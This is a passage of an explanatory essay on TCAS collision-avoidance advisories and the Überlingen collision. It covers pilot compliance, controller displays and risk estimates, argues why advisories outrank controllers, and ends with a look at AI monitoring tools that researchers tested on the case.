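Surprise and unfamiliarity make all these problems worse. *TCAS RA Survey* found that only about 30% of training covers the rarer RAs, such as those that send an aircraft through the other's altitude. About 5% of the pilots who had not followed an RA reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. The survey recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that crews don't know in advance. Misread instruments were once another major cause of incorrect responses. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 using the FAA Fast-Time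 Encounter Generator* (2009) describes the "wrong way" responses that the "level off" call was meant to prevent.

### When crews doubt the system

Pilots' distrust of TCAS can last beyond a single encounter. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) discusses a simulator study in which 30 pilots faced false warnings from TCAS and other safety systems. Crews who believed TCAS was malfunctioning were likely to switch it to TA-only mode, or even to standby. The false warnings also increased workload and caused unnecessary manoeuvres and diversions.

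Switching to TA-only mode is understandable when the system seems broken, but it also removes protection against real traffic. Other aircraft then treat this one as if it had no TCAS and do not coordinate their RAs with it. The rules on following RAs do not help, because the crew no longer receives any.

Some airliners fly without a TCAS that can issue resolution advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 122,068 flights from a 14-day period and found that 696 (0.6%) spent at least five minutes in TA-only mode above 10,000 feet. They think most of these crews selected the mode by mistake. On another 1.4% of flights, TCAS was out of service, switched off or not installed.

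### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

Airbus has tried to solve the problem by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Without its autopilot and flight director TCAS mode, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and steer a needle into a green arc. With the mode, an engaged autopilot stays on during an RA and flies the required vertical speed. If the pilot is flying by hand, the flight director, a set of guidance bars on the main display, shows how far to raise or lower the nose.

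Airbus built the function into the A380 and A350 partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. A companion function prevents many unnecessary RAs by slowing an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned level with traffic close by. Airbus presents it together with the first function, which helps crews fly the remaining RAs accurately.

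The design should work well against slow and weak responses, the largest group of failures in the radar study. If a surprised crew does nothing, most aircraft will not follow the RA, but an aircraft with this function will if the autopilot is engaged. The function helps much less when a pilot deliberately disregards an RA, because a pilot who trusts his eyes or the controller more than TCAS can still disconnect the autopilot.

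It would have given the Tupolev's crew only guidance bars, because the commander was already pushing the column forward when the RA came. The bars would have shown a climb, and the copilot could have pointed to them, but he had already told the instructor that the TCAS advisory was to climb.

There is little evidence from actual flights, so the case for the automatic function rests mainly on its design. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it, or give separate results for the A380 or A350.

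### Showing the RA to the controller

The other remedy, which the BFU recommended in 2004, is to send the RA to the controller's screen so that he does not contradict it. The data link exists, and the European radar study depended on it, but a controller sees the messages only if his centre has chosen to display them.

The first problem is delay, because the transponder sends the message only when the radar next interrogates it, and the ground system then needs time to process it. With updates every four seconds, an RA issued at 21:34:56 would have appeared in Zurich between about 21:35:00 and 21:35:04. The controller began to repeat his order at 21:35:03. A display might just have prevented this second order, which ended the argument in the Tupolev's cockpit, but it could not have prevented the first. The actual Zurich display updated every 12 seconds, so it would probably have shown the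 RA too late to prevent either order.

Filtering out false messages adds to the delay. Michalski and Drozdowski discarded RA messages that were corrupted or that appeared in only one update. A control centre that did the same would have to wait for a second update before showing an RA. In their study, 39% of "climb" RAs ended within 12 seconds.

The second problem is that the controller could respond badly to the information. The message shows only what TCAS has advised, so if he assumes that the crew is complying, he will often be wrong. If he sees that the crew is not complying, he may be tempted to issue an order based on a radar picture several seconds old, just as TCAS strengthens or reverses the RA. His order could then conflict with the new RA, which is the kind of conflict the display was meant to prevent.

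The rules would also need to specify what a controller must do when an RA appears on the screen. In Europe, the controller must stop giving instructions when the pilot reports an RA, so a displayed RA alone does not trigger this requirement. The simplest rule would be to give a displayed RA the same effect as a reported one, so that the controller stops instructing that aircraft and keeps others away from it. The display would then be worth having despite the delay, because pilots can report late, as the Boeing's crew did.

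### What compliance is worth

In the simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS reduces collision risk eightfold when one aircraft has it and about 62-fold when both have it and both crews respond. These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit depends on the pilots.

Suppose that each crew responds with probability $c$, independently of the other, and that a crew which does not respond leaves its aircraft no better protected than one without TCAS. The remaining risk, as a share of the risk without TCAS, is then:

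$$R = \frac{c^2}{62} + \frac{2c(1-c)}{8} + (1-c)^2$$

The three terms cover the cases in which both crews, one crew or neither crew responds.

| Share of crews that respond | Basis | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full compliance | 1.6% | 62-fold |
| 85% | Pilots' survey | 6.6% | 15-fold |
| 55% | Radar study, Method B | 27% | 4-fold |
| 31% | "Climb" and "descend" RAs only, Method B | 53% | 2-fold |

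The last two rows are too pessimistic because they count a weak response as no response, and even the Boeing captain's response would count as weak. The 85% row is probably more accurate for RAs in general. But it may be too optimistic for the dangerous encounters in which TCAS calls for a climb or a descent, and it leaves out the extra harm from an opposite response. Chabert's simulations of European traffic, in which one crew received RAs but did not follow them, give a similar 12-fold reduction at 85%.

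Even at 85% compliance, encounters in which at least one crew fails to respond account for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. Raising compliance to 95% would cut that risk by more than half. The new reversal logic reduced risk much less in Chabert's European model.

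## Why the advisory outranks the controller

The rule that an RA overrides a controller's instruction rests on two claims, that all crews need the same rule and that the rule should favour TCAS. The collision is strong evidence for the first claim but surprisingly weak evidence for the second, which needs other support.

### Four combinations

Over Lake Constance, the Tupolev's crew could climb as TCAS instructed or descend as the controller instructed, and the Boeing's crew could descend as TCAS instructed or stay at FL 360 as cleared. The table estimates the vertical distance between the aircraft when their paths crossed, 36 seconds after the RAs.

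The estimates assume that the Tupolev started 50 feet higher and that a crew following TCAS responded in the standard way, which moves an aircraft about 730 feet in that time. They also assume that the Tupolev began the controller's descent when the RA came, as it actually did. The last two columns differ only in the rate of that descent. The BFU treats 1,000 feet per minute as normal, and 1,500 allows for the controller's instruction to expedite.

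| Tupolev | Boeing | Distance if the controller's descent is at 1,000 ft/min | Distance if it is at 1,500 ft/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows TCAS, climbs | Follows TCAS, descends | 1,510 ft | 1,510 ft |
| Follows TCAS, climbs | Holds FL 360 | 780 ft | 780 ft |
| Follows the controller, descends | Holds FL 360 | 530 ft | 810 ft |
| Follows the controller, descends | Follows TCAS, descends | 200 ft, Boeing lower | 80 ft, Tupolev lower |

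The first three combinations leave more than 500 feet between the aircraft, so a slow or gentle response would reduce the margin but not eliminate it. The last combination, which is the one that occurred, is the only one in which both aircraft descend. The distance between them is then the difference between two similar descents, so a small change in either can eliminate it.

The table leaves out the later "increase" advisories, which make the last combination even less predictable. The BFU wrote that once both aircraft had started down, "the outcome was left to chance". If the Tupolev descended at 1,500 feet per minute, it would at first be slightly lower than the Boeing. An "increase descent" advisory 14 seconds after the first RA would then take the Boeing through the Tupolev's height to about 240 feet below it.

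### The controller's order on its own

The controller's order came too late to preserve the prescribed separation, but according to the BFU it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The flight data support this, since the Tupolev was at 34,890 feet when the aircraft met, about 1,100 feet below the level the Boeing would have held without TCAS.

If neither aircraft had carried TCAS that night, and everyone had otherwise acted as they did, the two would have missed each other.

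The near-collision over Suruga Bay fits the same pattern. The trainee controller gave his order to the wrong aircraft, but five seconds before the crossing the 747 was about 800 feet below the DC-10's original level. Had the DC-10 stayed level, even the mistaken order would have kept them apart. In both encounters, the controller's instructions or TCAS's would have been enough alone, and the danger arose because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS.

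TCAS was still the more reliable of the two sources. The Zurich controller's order would have worked in theory, but only because he happened to look back at the upper airspace when he did. By then, both aircraft had been on his frequency for more than four and a half minutes without his noticing the conflict. At a normal rate of descent, each further second of delay would have reduced the vertical separation by about 17 feet. TCAS would have issued its RAs at 21:34:56 whether or not he looked back.

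### Why a shared rule comes first

Deciding whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller is what game theorists call a coordination problem. As with driving on the left or the right, either rule works if everyone follows it. The BFU argues similarly that TCAS makes sense only if crews everywhere rely on it and comply, so only one procedure is permissible after a resolution advisory. Strictly, this argument shows only that the rule must be uniform, since a rule under which both crews ignored TCAS would also have saved everyone at Überlingen.

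Crews cannot solve the problem case by case, because neither crew knows what the other has been told or will do. Each would have to predict the other's choice, and people are not very good at that. Lee and Wolpert model mid-air encounters using level-K thinking, in which a level-1 player assumes that everyone else acts out of a fixed habit, a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. They cite experiments that place people somewhere between levels 1 and 2.

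A pilot reasoning at level 1 might expect the other aircraft to stay level, and so see no problem with descending beneath it. The Tupolev instructor may have made the same mistake. One of the BFU's possible explanations for his decision is that he did not know the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite RA. If both crews follow a fixed rule that the RA outranks the controller, neither has to guess what the other will do.

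### The reasons for favouring TCAS

The best reason is that TCAS coordinates both aircraft at once. A controller usually moves one aircraft and relies on the other to keep to its clearance. To move both, he has to make two transmissions. The first order to the Tupolev lasted almost eight seconds, so two of that length would have taken nearly half the time between the RAs and the collision. The aircraft may also be on different frequencies or under different centres, as these two were until five minutes before they collided.

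TCAS also works from newer information. It recalculates every second, while the Zurich radar picture updated every 12 seconds. In that time the aircraft came about 2.4 NM closer together, and an aircraft descending at 2,400 feet per minute lost 480 feet. The advantage is smaller where ground systems update every four seconds, and TCAS also has some lag. But a faster radar does little to shorten the time a controller needs to notice a conflict, decide on an instruction and give it.

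The voice channel is also a limitation, because it carries only one transmission at a time. The Boeing's crew had to wait for a free frequency before they could report their descent, and over Suruga Bay an open microphone blocked part of the controller's call to the DC-10. TCAS units exchange messages on separate frequencies and can announce the result in both cockpits at the same time, though they still depend on radio and need working transponders.

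The BFU puts most weight on timing. It gives the RA the highest priority because TCAS issues one only when other protection, such as a controller's separation, is inadequate or wrong. It groups TCAS with stall and ground proximity warnings, which are meant to break a chain of errors before it causes an accident. That description fits Überlingen well, since the RAs came in the same second that the aircraft came within the 7 NM separation minimum.

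A resolution advisory (RA) means only that two aircraft will come too close if they continue as TCAS projects. Many RAs occur when the controller has made no mistake and the aircraft are about to level off at a safe distance. The better argument for obeying an RA is that the crew cannot tell in time whether it is necessary. Following an unnecessary RA usually means a deviation of a few hundred feet, while refusing a necessary one can destroy two aircraft.

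Crews also don't have time to check an advisory with the controller before following it. In the time available at Überlingen, a crew that spent ten extra seconds checking would climb about 480 feet instead of 730. The BFU concluded that checking an advisory, whether with the controller or on other instruments, would defeat the purpose of TCAS.

### Could the controller have the last word?

"Always obey the controller" is also a shared rule, and it would be much simpler to explain to pilots who obey controllers all day, but it would have required the Boeing's crew to stay at FL 360. They had received no new order since the controller cleared them to that level.

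If the rule covered only new instructions that contradict an RA, both crews could obey it and their aircraft would still collide. The Tupolev's crew would descend because the controller had told them to, and the Boeing's crew would descend because nobody had told them otherwise.

If the rule also covered standing clearances, the Boeing would stay at FL 360 and the aircraft would pass safely. But a crew cruising under a controller's clearance could then never climb or descend for an RA, because the clearance would forbid it. TCAS would be just a traffic display in the airspace where airliners spend most of their time.

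This second version is coherent, and neither Überlingen nor Suruga Bay refutes it, since the controllers' orders would have worked in both. But when the controller notices nothing or cannot get through, the rule would give up the large reduction in collision risk that TCAS provides. This argument for TCAS depends on measurements, and it would be much weaker if ground systems detected nearly every conflict and could send coordinated instructions straight to both cockpits.

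A rule that crews follow whichever instruction comes first would do no better. The Tupolev's crew received the controller's order to descend before their RA to climb, and the Boeing's crew received only an RA to descend, so both aircraft would still have descended.

### What the controller can see

Controllers have information that TCAS lacks. TCAS depends on other aircraft's transponders, and according to the Tupolev's flight manual, above 18,000 feet it did not even display an aircraft that sent no altitude. A controller may see such an aircraft on radar or know of it from its crew. He may also know about high ground, or about a third aircraft that the advised manoeuvre would bring closer.

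The usual argument for putting the resolution advisory (RA) first is that it deals with the most urgent danger, an aircraft that may be about half a minute away. Following the RA typically takes the crew no more than halfway to the next flight level in use. The danger from terrain is covered because ground proximity warnings take priority over the RA.

That argument is persuasive for two airliners at cruising height. It is less persuasive lower down, where an aircraft that TCAS cannot detect may be just above one that has been told to climb. The controller might be the only person who knows it is there, and under the European rule he must not instruct the climbing aircraft once its crew has reported the RA. The American rule makes better use of his knowledge because it still lets him suggest a turn, but it also leaves more room for mistakes like the "2 o'clock" call that made the Tupolev's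 instructor look in the wrong direction.

### Discretion and machine error

The BFU accepted that the final decision should in principle belong to the pilot, but added that he has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Pilots might object that the rule takes the decision away from them while they remain responsible for their aircraft, but the BFU's point is hard to dispute for a night encounter at a closing speed of 710 knots. Three pilots saw the other aircraft's lights in good time, and the sighting did not help any of them choose a direction.

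The claim is weaker for what a pilot knows about his own aircraft. He may have a failed engine or a stall warning, and TCAS does not account for every limit on what his aircraft can do. The exception for danger to the aircraft exists for such cases. It should not cover a pilot's belief that his own assessment of the traffic is more reliable than the advisory, because the rule is meant to override that belief.

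The hardest objection is that a TCAS advisory can be wrong. The Boeing's crew followed theirs, as all crews are now required to do, and TCAS issued a further advisory to descend faster when a climb would have been safer.

That outcome is unacceptable, but there is still a reason to keep the rule. The captain could not have known that his RA had become wrong. A rule that let him reject it would also have let other crews reject correct RAs, which would happen far more often. In Chabert's simulations of European traffic, even with the faulty reversal logic, the risk of a near-collision was about eight times lower when both crews followed their RAs than when one did not.

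A good average does not help a crew that meets the fault, however. Unlike a pilot's error, an error in shared software is also present on thousands of aircraft at once. The last European deadline for correcting this one came more than 15 years after its discovery. For most of that time, regulators knew the system could fail in this way but still required crews to obey it. The figures made that requirement defensible, but having to obey a system with a known fault is a much stronger reason to repair the software quickly than to be content with the average.

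### How AI researchers have used the case

The collision has become a stock example in work on automated assistants for pilots and controllers. Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues (2025) cite it in *AIRHILT* as showing that RAs must always take precedence over controllers' clearances. "Always" is slightly too strong, as they partly acknowledge by noting that TCAS issues no RAs at low altitude. They built a simulator for testing assistants that combine radio calls, camera images and aircraft positions to flag conflicts before TCAS has to intervene.

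In preliminary tests with aircraft in conflict on a runway, the prototype took an average of 7.7 seconds to give its first warning, and speech recognition alone took about 5.9 seconds. That would be too slow after a resolution advisory, when a crew has five seconds to respond. It would have been quick enough at 21:30:11, when the Tupolev's crew reported FL 360 to a controller who already had the Boeing at that level, five minutes before the collision.

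Garib and colleagues leave open whether an assistant should advise the pilot, the controller or both. Überlingen is more relevant to that choice than to the one they cite it for. An assistant that prompts only one crew, or prompts a controller who then instructs only one crew, adds another source of instructions that the other crew doesn't know about. Before anyone used such an assistant, designers would have to decide whether it or TCAS takes priority when they conflict.

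The software by Luvini and colleagues, which checks spoken procedures against ICAO's rules, has the precedence of the RA written into it. In simplified notation, one of its formulas is:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\text{RA active}(a) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{controller orders descent}(a,\ell)\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $a$ is an aircraft and $\ell$ is a flight level. While an RA is active for an aircraft, the controller must not order it to descend to any level. A second formula requires an aircraft with a "climb" RA to start climbing within five seconds, and a third forbids it from descending.

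In the reconstruction of Überlingen, the software confirmed at 21:35:01, 31 seconds before the collision, that the Tupolev was violating its resolution advisory (RA). Two seconds later, it flagged the controller's second order. It also registered that the Tupolev's crew had not reported the RA.

Luvini and colleagues say that this reproduces the reasoning about precedence that the BFU documented, but it does so only in part. They took the rules from ICAO manuals of 2012 and 2016, so their software tested the crew's actions against a standard that did not clearly bind the crew in 2002. The formula is also stricter on the controller than ICAO's rules are, because it applies as soon as the RA is active, even if no pilot has reported it.

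The 31 seconds are a best case, because the software received the RA from the reconstructed onboard data, which no control centre had that night. Even with an immediate data link, the first alert would have reached the controller two seconds before he repeated his order, and he would have had to understand in that time that he should say nothing.

The software did less well on ordinary traffic. Luvini and colleagues tested it on three hours of recordings from an airport near Pittsburgh, in which human annotators had found 12 violations, mostly faulty readbacks. With the language model they consider fast enough for live use, the software found 67% of the violations, and 57% of its alerts were correct. A slower model raised these figures to 92% and 79%. They tested the formulas about RAs only on the Überlingen reconstruction, and no controller has yet worked with the system. The results are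 promising for reviewing recordings and for training, two of the uses they propose. They do not propose letting such a monitor overrule anyone, and these results would not justify it.

### What the inference depends on

The argument for obeying TCAS over a controller draws on particular features of TCAS, and a system without them cannot borrow the conclusion.

TCAS only tells pilots how to change vertical speed over the next half-minute or so to avoid a particular aircraft, after which the ordinary rules govern the flight path again. In most cases, the controller loses authority over one aircraft's vertical movement for less than a minute. A system that also chose routes or the order of landings would interfere with the controller's decisions on matters that depend on much more than the distance between two aircraft.

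The failures of TCAS are also reasonably well known. Engineers can list the aircraft it cannot detect and the heights at which it stops giving advice, and they can run its logic through large sets of simulated encounters. The fault in the reversal logic shows that a known failure may still be dangerous, but analysts had at least found it by examining recorded encounters and could describe the geometry that triggered it. The ways a language model might misunderstand a radio call are much harder to specify in advance.

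An RA outranks a controller's order mainly because the two TCAS units coordinate with each other. If each unit chose a direction without informing the other, both crews could follow their RAs perfectly and still descend together, so they would have no more reason to follow an RA than a controller's order. A monitor that alerts one control centre has no equivalent of this coordination.

Finally, a pilot normally carries out the manoeuvre. This is the most awkward of the four features, because the pilot's freedom to refuse also allowed the Tupolev to descend. That freedom protects against hazards outside the system's task, such as a stall, but it also means that some pilots will refuse wrongly. Airbus's automatic function flies the RA on autopilot, which suggests that the argument holds even when the pilot does not move the controls himself. He must still be able to disconnect the autopilot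 when following the RA would endanger the aircraft.
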